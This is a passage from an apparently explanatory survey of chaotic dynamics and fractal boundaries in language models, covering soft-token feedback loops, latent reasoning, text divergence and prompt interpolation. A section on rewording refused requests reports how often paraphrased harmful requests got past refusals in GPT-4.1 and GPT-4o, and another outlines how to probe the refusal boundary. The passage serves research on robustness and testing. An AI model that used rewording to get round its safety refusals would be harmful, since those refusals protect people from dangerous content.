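Another approach is to verify the program's code, including its floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for this with the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use as an activation function. Over the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

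Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. The largest was a network with about 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so this approach is still far from verifying a language model with billions of weights.

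Networks that calculate with integers or fixed-point numbers may be easier to verify. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers stay within range, and Szász and colleagues point out that fixed-point arithmetic can keep rounding error within known limits.

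## Models that feed their output back

The proof that a single pass has a simple boundary relies on a fixed number of layers, and feedback removes that limit. When a model takes its own output as its next input, it applies the same function repeatedly, and each repetition can fold the boundary again, as each added layer did with the map T. Any fixed number of steps is equivalent to one long pass, so the boundary is still simple at a fine enough scale. But where the loop ends up in the long run depends on infinitely many steps, and the basins of those final states can have truly fractal boundaries, as in Newton's method.

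Attention layers alone seem able to produce chaos if they repeat forever. In *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, Mireles James (2026) studied an idealized model in which tokens move around an ellipse and the weights never change. The study found strong numerical evidence of chaos with only three tokens. In a system of 60 tokens, 26 of the 40 computed Lyapunov exponents were above 0.01. A real language model has different weights in each layer and stops after the last one, so any long repetition has to come from feeding its output back.

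A model can feed back an average of token embeddings, an internal state, or ordinary text. Averages and internal states vary continuously, so a tiny difference between two runs can survive each step and grow. Text is made of whole tokens, so a difference too small to change any token doesn't change the text that is fed back.

### Feeding back an average token

A language model normally chooses one token at each step and adds it to the text. Soft Thinking, a recent method for reasoning, instead feeds back the average embedding of the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so the model doesn't have to commit to a single word. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified version of this loop. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single embedding x and computes a score z_t for each possible next token t. The scores give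 the probabilities

p_t = exp(z_t / T) / (sum of exp(z_s / T) over all tokens s),

and the next state is the average embedding

F(x) = sum of p_t e_t over all tokens t,

where e_t is the embedding of token t. F(x) then takes the place of x after the same prompt. The temperature T controls how evenly the probability is spread: a low temperature concentrates it on the leading token. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model Jones examined most closely, x is a list of 896 numbers and the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens.

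The derivative of F describes how one step stretches a very small difference between two states. Jones writes it as a product,

DF = (1/T) · C · J.

J is the network's Jacobian, which gives the change in the model's final internal state when x changes slightly. C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the probabilities p_t. It is large when several tokens with very different embeddings share the probability, and zero when one token has all of it. (In models with separate embeddings for input and output, C is the covariance between the two.)

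Near-ties amplify differences through C. If only two tokens compete, with probabilities p and 1 − p, then C is proportional to p(1 − p). At a tie, a tiny change in the scores moves probability from one token to the other, which shifts the average embedding toward the token that gains. The same change moves almost no probability when one token is far ahead. The table gives the factor p(1 − p)/T for several temperatures and margins.

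| Temperature | Exact tie | Margin of 1 | Margin of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |

At high temperatures, the factor is small everywhere, and Jones proves that above some temperature the loop shrinks every difference and always reaches the same fixed point. But he estimates that this temperature is at least 2,700 for the 0.5B model, so the theorem has little bearing on realistic settings. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop approaches greedy decoding, which has finitely many possible states and so must eventually repeat. Differences then grow only where the top tokens are nearly tied. In four long temperature sweeps, Jones found chaos only between about 0.63 and 1.9, and the loop repeated at some temperatures within that range.

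The network's Jacobian is as necessary for chaos as the near-ties are. If the network passed x through unchanged, a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output would lower a kind of energy at every step. The loop could then never return to a state it had left, which rules out cycles and chaos.

### Chaos next to repeating text

Jones mapped how the loop's behavior changes with temperature and steering strength. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state at a middle layer. His main vector was the difference between the average states for eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones. For each pair of temperature and strength values, he ran the loop for 300 steps, measured the largest Lyapunov exponent over the next 300, and checked whether the state repeated with a period of up to 32. He classed a pair as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and he found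 no period.

On a map of 512 by 512 settings, 30% were chaotic. At most of the others, the loop repeated a short text such as "is it" or "The existence". The text here is the most probable token at each step, since no token is ever selected in the loop. Some of the chaos was transient. When Jones continued 384 chaotic runs from two such maps for 100,000 steps, 65 of them settled into a repeating cycle, after 600 to 97,500 steps.

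He found similar behavior in many other models. Without any steering, changing the temperature produced chaos in 11 of 14 models tested on regular grids. Among the largest models, a steered Llama-3.3-70B was chaotic at 20.8% of the settings on one map, while a steered Qwen2.5-72B had only six confirmed chaotic settings out of 1,024. Random steering vectors produced slightly more chaos than the philosophical vector of the same length, so chaos did not depend on the vector's meaning. Chaos also appeared with every prompt he tried on the 0.5B model, including one made of a single random vector, but the prompt determined which settings were chaotic. The chaotic settings of the other prompts overlapped those of the original prompt by only 1% to 37%, so a map made with one prompt does not reliably show which settings are chaotic with another.

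Parts of these maps have structure at ever finer scales. At one temperature, the cycle "is it" disappears when the steering strength s passes 0.0628. Just beyond that value, the loop still slows down near where the cycle used to be. It produces several pairs such as "is it", moves away and comes back. If it returns exactly to where it started, the text repeats with a new, longer period. These repeating texts occupy a series of thin stripes on the map, with periods 6, 8, 10 and so on. Each stripe's text has one more pair of words than the last, and the stripe lies closer to the value of s where the cycle disappears. The distance to that value shrinks roughly as 1/N², where N is the number of pairs. Jones fitted a law of this form to the stripes with periods 16 to 20, and it predicted the distances to the edges of the stripes with periods 22 to 30 to within 3%.

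If this series continued forever, the edges of its stripes would have a box-counting dimension of about 1/3 along a line in s, and an uncertainty exponent of about 2/3. This is much milder than in training, where the exponents are near zero. The boundary also separates settings rather than inputs, as in the maps of learning rates.

Elsewhere on the map, a cycle of period 3 doubles its period repeatedly on the way to chaos. The intervals between doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.669, known as Feigenbaum's constant. Jones followed nine doublings, up to period 1,536, and the last measured factor was 4.6688. Iterating z² + c with real c produces the same sequence of doublings, so a language model with hundreds of millions of weights can behave, in places, almost exactly like a one-line formula.

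The outcome can also depend on the starting state. In a coarser scan of the main map, this happened at about 20% of settings, where the model could produce either of two families of repeating text. Jones proved that the 0.5B model has a cycle of period 8 at one setting and cycles of periods 2 and 3 at another, all of which attract nearby states. The proofs use interval arithmetic, which tracks guaranteed upper and lower limits through a calculation. The neighborhoods proven to lead to the cycles of periods 2 and 3 have radii of only about 10^(−205) and 10^(−211). There is numerical evidence for chaos, but no proof.

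### What rounding does in a loop

Changing the batch size changes how a GPU rounds its sums. A loop can then shrink or amplify the resulting difference. Jones tested this with 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the 0.5B model. He ran each loop twice in 64-bit arithmetic from the same start, changing only how the GPU grouped the computations.

| Result | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
|---|---|---|
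| States moved more than 1% apart within 1,500 steps | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Text differed within the last 500 steps | 173 of 192 | 7 of 192 |

When the shapes of the computations stayed the same, every pair of runs was identical to the last bit, which confirms that rounding started the differences. The differences grew at a rate consistent with the Lyapunov exponents. At an exponent of 0.3, typical on one of the maps, a difference of 10^(−16) grows to 1% in a little over 100 steps.

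Periodic loops lost this advantage in BF16, where almost all pairs, including periodic ones, separated within one or two steps. BF16 keeps so few digits that even a loop that shrinks differences has little chance to do so.

In a complete Soft Thinking system, the effect on answers was smaller and harder to attribute. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 256 school mathematics problems, compared with 2.3% under greedy decoding. But the model solved at most 30% of the problems with this system and 89% with greedy decoding. When the same system fed back only the most probable token, changing the batch size changed 17.6% of answers, which Jones could not distinguish statistically from 21%. In three models trained for reasoning, 158 of the 161 changed answers came from problems where at least one of the two runs hit a length limit. When both runs finished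 within the limits, 3 of 480 answers changed.

The text alone does not reliably show whether the loop is chaotic. Of 1,400 settings along one line, Jones found 182 that were chaotic. In 65 of those, the most probable tokens repeated in exactly the same order for all 2,000 steps while the underlying probabilities kept changing chaotically. A monitor that checked only the text would have classified these 65 loops as periodic.

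None of this carries over directly to ordinary text generation. In Jones's loop, the prompt and window are fixed, so the model receives one fed-back embedding and has no record of earlier steps. An ordinary reply grows by one token at a time, and the model can attend to all the earlier tokens. To test whether chaos in the loop predicts anything about ordinary answers, Jones gave Qwen2.5-7B 4,000 multiplication problems. The model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose soft-token loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared once he controlled for problem difficulty.

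### Reasoning in a hidden state

Some reasoning models do their intermediate work without producing text. They keep an internal, or latent, state and run the same layers on it repeatedly until the answer they decode from it stops changing. The problem and the weights determine how each pass updates the state, and the solution should be a fixed point of that update. The first latent state is usually arbitrary, for example a random vector.

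Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, tested how much the starting state matters by keeping the problem fixed and varying the start over random two-dimensional slices of the latent space, which for Sudoku has 97 × 512 = 49,664 dimensions. For each point on a grid, they counted the loops the model needed before its answer stopped changing. As the problems got harder, maps of this convergence time became fractal, with starts that converged quickly right next to starts that converged slowly.

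The team found this pattern in Sudoku, mazes, visual puzzles and Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They used a different model for each task. Two other pairings of model and task, one for mazes and one for Countdown, gave similar results, although the patterns looked different.

The delays come from saddle points, which are states that attract a run from some directions and push it away in others. If a run's distance from a saddle along the outgoing direction doubles with each loop, it takes about 10 loops to grow from 0.001 to 1, and about 20 to grow from 0.000001 to 1. Two runs that pass the saddle on opposite sides also leave in opposite directions, and may then meet different saddles on the way to the solution. Neighboring starts can therefore take very different numbers of loops to reach the same solution, and the motion before they reach it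 is transient chaos.

Lai and colleagues decoded the latent states near these saddles and found answers that were almost correct: grids with a repeated digit in Sudoku, and dead ends in mazes. They also measured how far apart neighboring runs moved before coming together again. On problems where this separation was larger, the decoded answer changed more often along the way.

A small experiment showed how the saddles can arise in training. The team trained a looped transformer to solve eight equations with eight unknowns, where each unknown could be 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, the model had several stable fixed points, most of them wrong answers, and runs went smoothly to a nearby one. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers lost their stability and became saddles. Runs could then escape from them, and the model began to solve the problems. The same change made the length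 of a run hard to predict, and the fractal pattern in convergence times appeared at this point.

### Time and answer

The fractal pattern in these maps is in how long a model takes to reach an answer, not in which answer it gives. This is partly because Lai and colleagues included a slice in their statistics only if at least 90% of its starts reached the model's final solution. If every start in a slice reaches the same answer, the slice has no boundary between answers, however intricate its map of times. The excluded slices included those where the start did affect the answer, so the statistics don't measure the shape of the boundaries there.

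Differences in convergence time can still lead to different answers if a developer limits the number of loops. A run that is near a saddle when it reaches the limit returns an almost correct answer, while a run from a neighboring starting point has already finished. The boundary between starting points that give correct and incorrect answers is then a contour of the convergence-time map. This could matter for a safety check that must finish within a fixed time, even if the model would always reach the right verdict given enough time.

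To compare many problems, the team used basin entropy, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are at a chosen resolution. They divided each slice into boxes and computed

−(sum of p_i ln p_i)

in each, where p_i is the share of starts in the box with convergence time i. The basin entropy is the average over all boxes. A box where all starts take equally long scores 0. If half take 10 loops and half take 15, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Basin entropy rose strongly with the average number of loops, which the team used as a measure of difficulty.

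Part of that rise may come from the measure itself. A box can contain only a few different times if every run finishes within three or four loops, but it can contain many if runs take between 10 and 100 loops, even where the time varies smoothly across the slice. Lai and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty exponent for each slice and found that it agreed broadly with the entropy, but they used separations of only one to five pixels, a range of less than a factor of ten.

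Magnifying individual maps gives better evidence. The team did this for one model each on Sudoku, mazes and Countdown, and reports that some reasoning models kept a similar level of detail at finer scales. Others produced "slim fractals", in which the dimension falls at finer scales until the boundary is an ordinary curve. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) with friction also produces these, because its chaotic motion dies out as it loses energy. Lai and colleagues expect most reasoning models to lose their chaos similarly, since designers build these models to settle on an answer.

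A limit on the number of loops also forces a model's boundaries to become simple at some scale. The Sudoku solver Equilibrium Reasoner ran for at most 24 loops in these tests, which makes it a deep network with a fixed number of layers, so the proof for a single pass applies. The scale at which its boundaries become simple may still be too small to reach in practice.

### One token changes and the texts part

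In ordinary generation, the model adds a whole token to its context at each step. With greedy decoding, a small internal difference doesn't affect the text as long as the same token remains the most probable. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) tracks such differences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They shifted the prompt's embeddings by a random vector of length 0.00035 or 0.0004, large enough to stand out from rounding error but too small to change the first token, and compared the hidden states and text with those of another run.

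At first both runs produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then at some step two candidate tokens had such similar scores that the difference in hidden states changed which one the model produced. Each run then had a different token in its context, and the distance grew quickly before leveling off. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern.

The hidden difference persists while the runs produce identical tokens because the model can still attend to the altered prompt. Jaca and colleagues tested this by limiting how many previous tokens the attention layers could reach. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium-sized windows, they often stayed identical permanently, because the runs produced enough identical tokens to push the altered prompt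 out of reach, leaving them with the same context and no difference to amplify. With long windows, the prompt stayed within reach and the texts diverged after a delay.

Feeding back whole tokens can erase a small difference or turn it into a large one in a single step. In the soft-token loop, by contrast, the state is continuous, and a small difference normally shrinks or grows without vanishing completely.

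### Where small changes can redirect a discussion

The margin indicates where a text is vulnerable to such a change. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested this on a committee of five agents, all run on Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding. The committee spent 20 rounds discussing three ways to finance health care and then made a decision. Without interference, the discussion repeated exactly. The researchers added a vector to the model's internal state near the last layer at selected tokens and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

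| Test | Share of trials in which the text changed |
|---|---|
| Tokens with a low margin | 604 of 5,120 (11.8%) |
| Tokens with a high margin | 0 of 2,560 |
| Push that reduces the margin | 43.3% of 360 |
| Push that increases the margin | 2.5% |

The largest pushes in the first two rows were as long as the internal state, far larger than rounding would cause. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai found that with pushes of up to a tenth of that length, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 trials at low margins and still in none of 1,920 at high margins. Similar tests with other policy questions and a smaller model gave the same contrast, with a few exceptions at high margins.

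In the 15 changed discussions that were continued to the end, the wording stayed different, but only four showed a later change in the agents' stated preferences or the final decision. Three of those ended with a different decision. In the rest, the other agents often ignored the altered passage, or the discussion returned to the same conclusion. These results show that changing one token in the middle of a discussion can change the decision, but three in 15 is not an estimate of how often this would happen in normal use, because the 15 cases were selected for having text that had already changed.

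A developer could not have found these weak points by replaying the discussion exactly, no matter how many times. Recording the margins would at least show which tokens to examine.

### Why "chaos" is a difficult word for text

A Lyapunov exponent describes how very small differences grow, but two different texts differ by at least one token, so there is no arbitrarily small difference to start from. Slightly changing the prompt's embeddings doesn't solve this. The reply stays the same unless the change alters which token scores highest at some step, and then the two replies differ by at least one token.

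Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential growth to the distances between hidden states, but the fits were usually poor because the distances grew in jumps. They therefore also used the first-divergence time, the number of tokens before the two texts first differ, which measures sensitivity without assuming a particular rate of growth. They still describe their results as signatures of chaos, partly because the hidden states remain bounded and show patterns that resemble those of known chaotic systems. They also report fractal structure in the path a reply takes through the model's hidden states, not in a boundary between replies. They treat the measured fractal dimension as a rough indicator.

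Farid points out that the state of a text generator is the whole context, which gets longer with every token and never returns to an earlier value. A repetition loop is therefore periodic only in the recent tokens. If the model dropped old tokens to stay within a fixed window, there would be finitely many possible contexts, so deterministic decoding would eventually repeat and, strictly speaking, could not be chaotic. However, with the vocabulary and 3,096-token window of the model that Jaca and colleagues used, there are about 10^(16,000) possible contexts, so the repetition might never occur in practice.

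In a survey, Farid lists the diverging replies reported by Jaca and colleagues as a measurement, but also writes that nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for text generation. Both can be true because one can observe that texts diverge without being able to assign a rate to the divergence. Jaca and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues (2025) that introduced a modified quantity, "quasi-Lyapunov exponents", to measure how sensitive a model is to perturbations from layer to layer. These exponents describe how perturbations grow within a single forward pass, not from one generated token to the next.

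Shimao and Khern-am-nuai explicitly make no claim about long-run chaos, because they observe only whether a token changes within a short time. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, studied a larger loop in which each complete reply becomes the material for the next request. The text's meaning settled into a stable region when the request was to paraphrase it, but kept wandering when the request was to negate it. Tacheny calls these behaviors "contractive" and "exploratory", and defines them by similarity scores over a limited number of rounds, because the usual mathematical conditions are impossible to check for text. Such wandering is weaker evidence of chaos than a positive exponent, but the result suggests that an instruction that makes successive texts more alike should make a loop easier to test.

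The shape of the boundary between replies is a separate question from chaos, and the proof for a single pass partly answers it. In a model with curved units, a prompt embedding produces a given 200-token reply under greedy decoding when each token scores higher than every alternative at its step. These comparisons are between smooth scores, so the region of embeddings that produce the reply has a simple boundary at a fine enough scale. The same is true for any group of replies up to a fixed length, such as all refusals, because the group is finite. But the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, and so can the number of regions. Near a refusal boundary, the regions could be packed closely enough to look fractal over the range of scales a tester can reach. Farid found no study that had looked for a fractal boundary in text generation.

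## Moving from one prompt to another

If a language model refuses one prompt and complies with another, its behavior has to change somewhere between them. One way to find the change is prompt interpolation, which moves in small steps from the embeddings of the first prompt to those of the second and records the output at each step. Another is to reword the first prompt into the second, changing a word or phrase at a time, as users do.

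Text prompts are isolated points in the embedding space. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10^103 prompts of 20 tokens, but none has others arbitrarily close to it, so strictly speaking there is no boundary among them. Any fractal boundary would have to lie in the space between prompts, which typed text cannot reach. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can reach that space by feeding the model embeddings directly.

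### The nearest evidence for a fractal

Nobody seems to have published, even informally, a measurement of fractal structure along an interpolation between two language model prompts. Research on the fractal structure of language is a separate matter, since it studies statistical patterns that recur at different lengths within a text. The nearest evidence comes from *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, in which Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of 50 steps to produce a picture. They switched off all randomness after the starting noise, so that noise and the prompt fully determined the picture.

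They kept the prompt fixed and mixed three random noise patterns in varying proportions, which gives a plane of starting points. They generated 60,000 images from each of three such planes. On one plane, a region that produced lions bordered a region that produced mountains. As they magnified this boundary, they saw similar patterns at every scale, from steps of 10^(−5) down to 10^(−8), the limit of their 16-bit precision.

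That is a range of three powers of ten, but Lobashev and colleagues don't report a fractal dimension. Rounding may also have produced some of the detail. Just below 1, 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart. If the generator stored its starting noise in this format, a step of 10^(−5) would leave most of the numbers unchanged, and rounding would determine which ones changed. The speckle that Islam and colleagues found at a near-tie arose in a similar way. Repeating the magnification in 32-bit arithmetic would show whether the pattern stays the same.

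Lobashev and colleagues also argue that the generator's Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input, becomes infinite at these boundaries. They support this with a simplified model in which each picture is a single number, and the numbers form two clusters around −1 and 1 with standard deviation σ. The gap between two starting points near 0 grows at the rate

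(β/2) · (1 + (1 − σ²)/σ⁴),

where β sets the speed of the process. Reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this rate about 10,000 times larger. But however large it gets, positive starting points go to the cluster around 1 and negative ones to the cluster around −1. The switch becomes as abrupt as one likes, while the boundary remains the single point 0.

### Between apples and bananas

The most detailed interpolations for language models come from *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, by Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025). They took a question such as "Are apples red?" and replaced the embedding of "apples" with points on the straight line from "apples" to "bananas". Llama 3's answer, one of six models' they tested, changed smoothly from yes to no. When they asked instead whether the interpolated item was a fruit, the answer stayed yes along the whole line.

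When they asked for the fruit's most common color, the model answered green in the middle but not at either end. Some of the other models did the same. When they asked Llama 3 to repeat the word, it produced only tokens related to apples and bananas, so the point in the middle was not the embedding of some green fruit. Between "cats" and "dogs", the models always recognized an animal, but their answer to whether it meowed depended on the position along the line.

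The team then tested 50 pairs of words with four yes-or-no questions each, taking 40 steps along each line. They could use only 59% of the cases, because interpolation requires both sentences to have the same number of tokens. They measured sharpness as the steepest slope of the answer's score divided by the score's total range. If the line has length 1, a steady change has a sharpness of 1, and a change that happens within a single step has a sharpness of 40. The average was 6.2, and the models ranged from 5.0 (Llama 3 8B) to 9.3 (Phi-3 Medium). At a sharpness of 6.2, a score changing at its steepest rate would take about a sixth of the line to cover its full range.

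Under greedy decoding, a smooth change in scores still produces a sudden change in the answer, at the point where "no" overtakes "yes", and a line can have more than one such point. In 21% of cases, a score along the line was at least five percentage points above or below both of its end values, so the end values don't always show how the score changes between them.

In another experiment, the model's answer switched several times along one path. Marro and colleagues gradually reduced the weight that the attention layers gave to a repeated word, as if each copy took up less time in the sentence. When they did this to four copies of "apple" and asked Llama 3 how many fruits the sentence mentioned, its answers included every number from 1 to 4, and the probabilities changed smoothly between them.

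These results make it unlikely that answers to such questions switch back and forth many times at the scale of the steps. They can't rule out finer structure where two answers are almost tied, since a band narrower than a fortieth of the line could fall between two steps.

### Sudden switches inside a model

Interpolation also works on a model's internal state. In an informal experiment, the experimenter always gave Gemma 3 27B the text "The capital of France is" but overwrote its state at one layer with a blend of the states for this text and for a prompt about a cat on a mat. The cat prompt's share of the blend rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. The output was identical from 0 to 50%, changed at 60%, and then stayed the same up to 100%. On a path between a prompt for a story and the one about France, the output took four different forms.

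Eleven blends show that the text changes in jumps, but they are too few to show what happens within a jump. Some jumps are unavoidable because text consists of whole tokens.

A sudden switch can come from a completely flat boundary. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, predict when a model will start to produce undesirable text, using three averages of its internal states at a late layer. C is the average for the conversation so far, B for examples of desirable text, and D for examples of undesirable text. Their rule is that undesirable text comes immediately if

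C · (D − B) > 0.

For fixed B and D, the states where this product equals zero form a flat sheet. The method was tested on three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, with seven models of up to 12 billion weights. In 19 of 21 cases, it correctly predicted whether undesirable text would come immediately or later.

There are too few cases to show that the real boundary is flat. Even if it is flat at the measured layer, earlier layers could fold the input space, which would make the boundary among prompts complicated. But these switches happened without random sampling, and a rule that doesn't involve fractals predicted most of them.

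### Irregular token embeddings

Tokens may be unevenly arranged in the embedding space. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests the common assumption that they lie on or near a manifold, a space that looks flat up close, like the surface of a ball. The test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a smooth manifold of dimension d, this count grows like r^d, so plotting it against r on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with slope d. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope was about 53.

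A statistically significant change in slope means the neighborhood is either not a manifold or very sharply curved. Robinson and colleagues also tested whether tokens fit a looser structure, called a fiber bundle, in which the slope can fall as r grows but can't rise. They found tokens that violated the manifold assumption in all four models (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B), and tokens that violated the looser assumption in all but Pythia. Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but different irregular tokens, so the irregularities depend on training.

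Robinson and colleagues predict that if two prompts mean the same but only one contains an irregular token, the reply to that one will probably be less stable. They support this with a theorem about when irregularities survive into the output. Let w be the number of tokens in the context window, ℓ the length of each embedding, d the dimension of a smooth space that contains all the tokens, and m the number of output tokens collected. The irregularities survive in typical transformers if

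2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w.

For example, if d is an eighth of ℓ, the output must be more than a quarter as long as the context window. Mistral and Pythia met the conditions when the team estimated d from small distances.

The theorem shows that the map from prompts to outputs is a topological embedding. Such a map is continuous and sends different prompts to different outputs, so irregular shapes among the prompts reappear among the outputs. This is weaker than the prediction, because a continuous map doesn't have to turn small changes into large ones. The slopes describe how the tokens are spread out, not where a model's replies change, so an irregular token is not evidence of a fractal boundary. Robinson and colleagues tested the token embeddings but not the stability of the replies. A direct test would compare replies to paraphrases with and without irregular tokens.

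### Rewording a refused request

Many more measurements come from rewording prompts than from interpolating between them. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) tried 25 variants of each of about 65 harmful requests that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, had refused.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Variants refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Original requests with at least one variant that got full or partial compliance | 31.8% | 27.7% |

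If every variant had the same independent chance of getting through, about 5%, around 70% of the original requests would have had at least one success. The actual share was less than half that, so the successes came from a minority of requests. Success depended more on the kind of content requested than on the style of rewording. Most requests therefore seem to lie well inside the region of refusals, with a minority close to its edge.

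Some variants in this study asked for less detail or a more general description, which can make a different reply appropriate, so not every change of decision was a mistake. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) deals with this problem by comparing paraphrases that keep the intent the same.

Random sampling can also change a decision. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 8B was given 876 harmful requests under 20 configurations of random seed and temperature. For 32% of the requests, the decision varied across configurations even though the wording stayed the same. Heverin found about the same share with rewording, though the models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Running each variant only once with random sampling therefore doesn't show how much of the instability comes from the wording.

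### Close variants of easy questions

Repeated tries help separate the two effects. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four variants correctly on four tries each averaged 85.8%.

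If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time, and four in a row right 89% of the time. The measured 85.8% is much closer to the second figure, so the errors must cluster on a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and the rest from questions it answered correctly on only some tries.

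A model's failure on one of these difficult questions was only weak evidence that it would fail on the other variants. For each of the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any error, the model made errors on just one variant and got the other three right every time. Different models often failed on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question and made few errors on the other three.

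A tester would fear isolated failures of this kind from a complicated boundary, but the benchmark exaggerates how common they are. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed. The variants also differ more than paraphrases do, since they can change the objects, the picture or even the correct answer. Errors in reading pictures made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the best nine models scored 83% to 97% by the strict measure on families without pictures. The models also used their normal sampling settings instead of greedy decoding.

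Many rewordings of a prompt don't change a model's behavior. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight of nine models always gave consistent answers to paraphrased questions about values, whereas people did so about 85% of the time. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 paraphrased prompts and found no reliable change in how often the models showed the behavior under study. The second result is weaker evidence of stability than the first, because individual changes can cancel out in an average.

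### Agents and paraphrase

An agent works through a task in many steps, so it has more opportunities to go wrong after a change in wording. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tests 29 types of paraphrase and notes that an agent that misreads an instruction can carry the mistake through its later actions.

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested ten models on about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. Some variants used paraphrases or synonyms, while others changed the order or formatting or added distracting text. With the size of the change held equal, paraphrases and synonyms altered the final answer more often, by 19.7 percentage points. The gap was 11.1 points without the Qwen models, so its size depends heavily on which models are tested. Two changes of equal size by one measure can therefore have very different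 effects, which makes "nearby" hard to define for prompts.

Even a large change of wording may leave an agent's overall behavior the same. In *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), agents had access to the files of simulated public services. Nine models produced a document or set themselves a task in 17% of runs with open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want." and in 19% with "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." An explicit request for a summary raised the share to 86% in the main set of ten models. That request changed the meaning of the instruction much more than the rewording did, so the jump need not reflect a fragile boundary.

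### How to test for a fractal

Rewording prompts shows that some of them lie close to a boundary, but it doesn't show the boundary's shape. If changing one word changes a model's decision 5% of the time, the boundary could be fractal, or it could be smooth and run close to many prompts. Distinguishing the two requires measuring how the share of changed decisions falls as the edits get smaller.

A researcher could count pairs of nearby points in the embedding space that have different outcomes, as in the measurement for Newton's method. The outcome could be refusal or compliance, judged by a fixed rule. The table shows f(ε), the share of nearby pairs with different outcomes, in four hypothetical cases.

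| Source of the changes | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth boundary | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Fractal boundary with α = 0.5 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.32% |
| Boundary with no detail finer than 0.01 | 10% | 3.2% | 0.32% | 0.032% |
| Smooth boundary plus 1% noise | 10.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Noise could easily make a smooth boundary look fractal. The boundary in the last row is smooth, but a straight line fitted to that row on logarithmic scales has a slope of about 0.33, which suggests a fractal. The mistake is visible in the individual values, which level off near 1% instead of continuing to fall.

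Greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels would remove most of this noise, but not the speckle where the top tokens are nearly tied. The researcher would have to repeat the measurement in 64-bit arithmetic and use only the values of ε at which the two measurements agree.

Estimating f(ε) to within about 10% of its value takes around 100 changed outcomes, which means testing a million pairs if outcomes change in 0.01% of pairs. Magnifying the boundary takes fewer replies. The researcher could test 1,000 points on the line between a refused prompt and an answered one, find two neighboring points with different outcomes, place 1,000 new points between them, and repeat. Three rounds take about 3,000 replies and reach a billionth of the original distance. At a smooth boundary, each magnified view would normally contain one switch between refusing and answering, while at a fractal boundary it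 would keep containing several. Since a boundary can be fractal in some places and smooth in others, the researcher would need to repeat the test on many lines.

With real text, the size of a change could be the number of words replaced, as long as the meaning stays the same. A 20-word prompt with ten suitable substitutes for each word has 200 variants that differ by one word and 19,000 that differ by two. The number of changed words can range only from one to 20, little more than one power of ten, which is too narrow a range to establish a fractal. Testing the variants would still show how often a model's decision depends on the user's choice of words.

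## What safe samples say about nearby inputs

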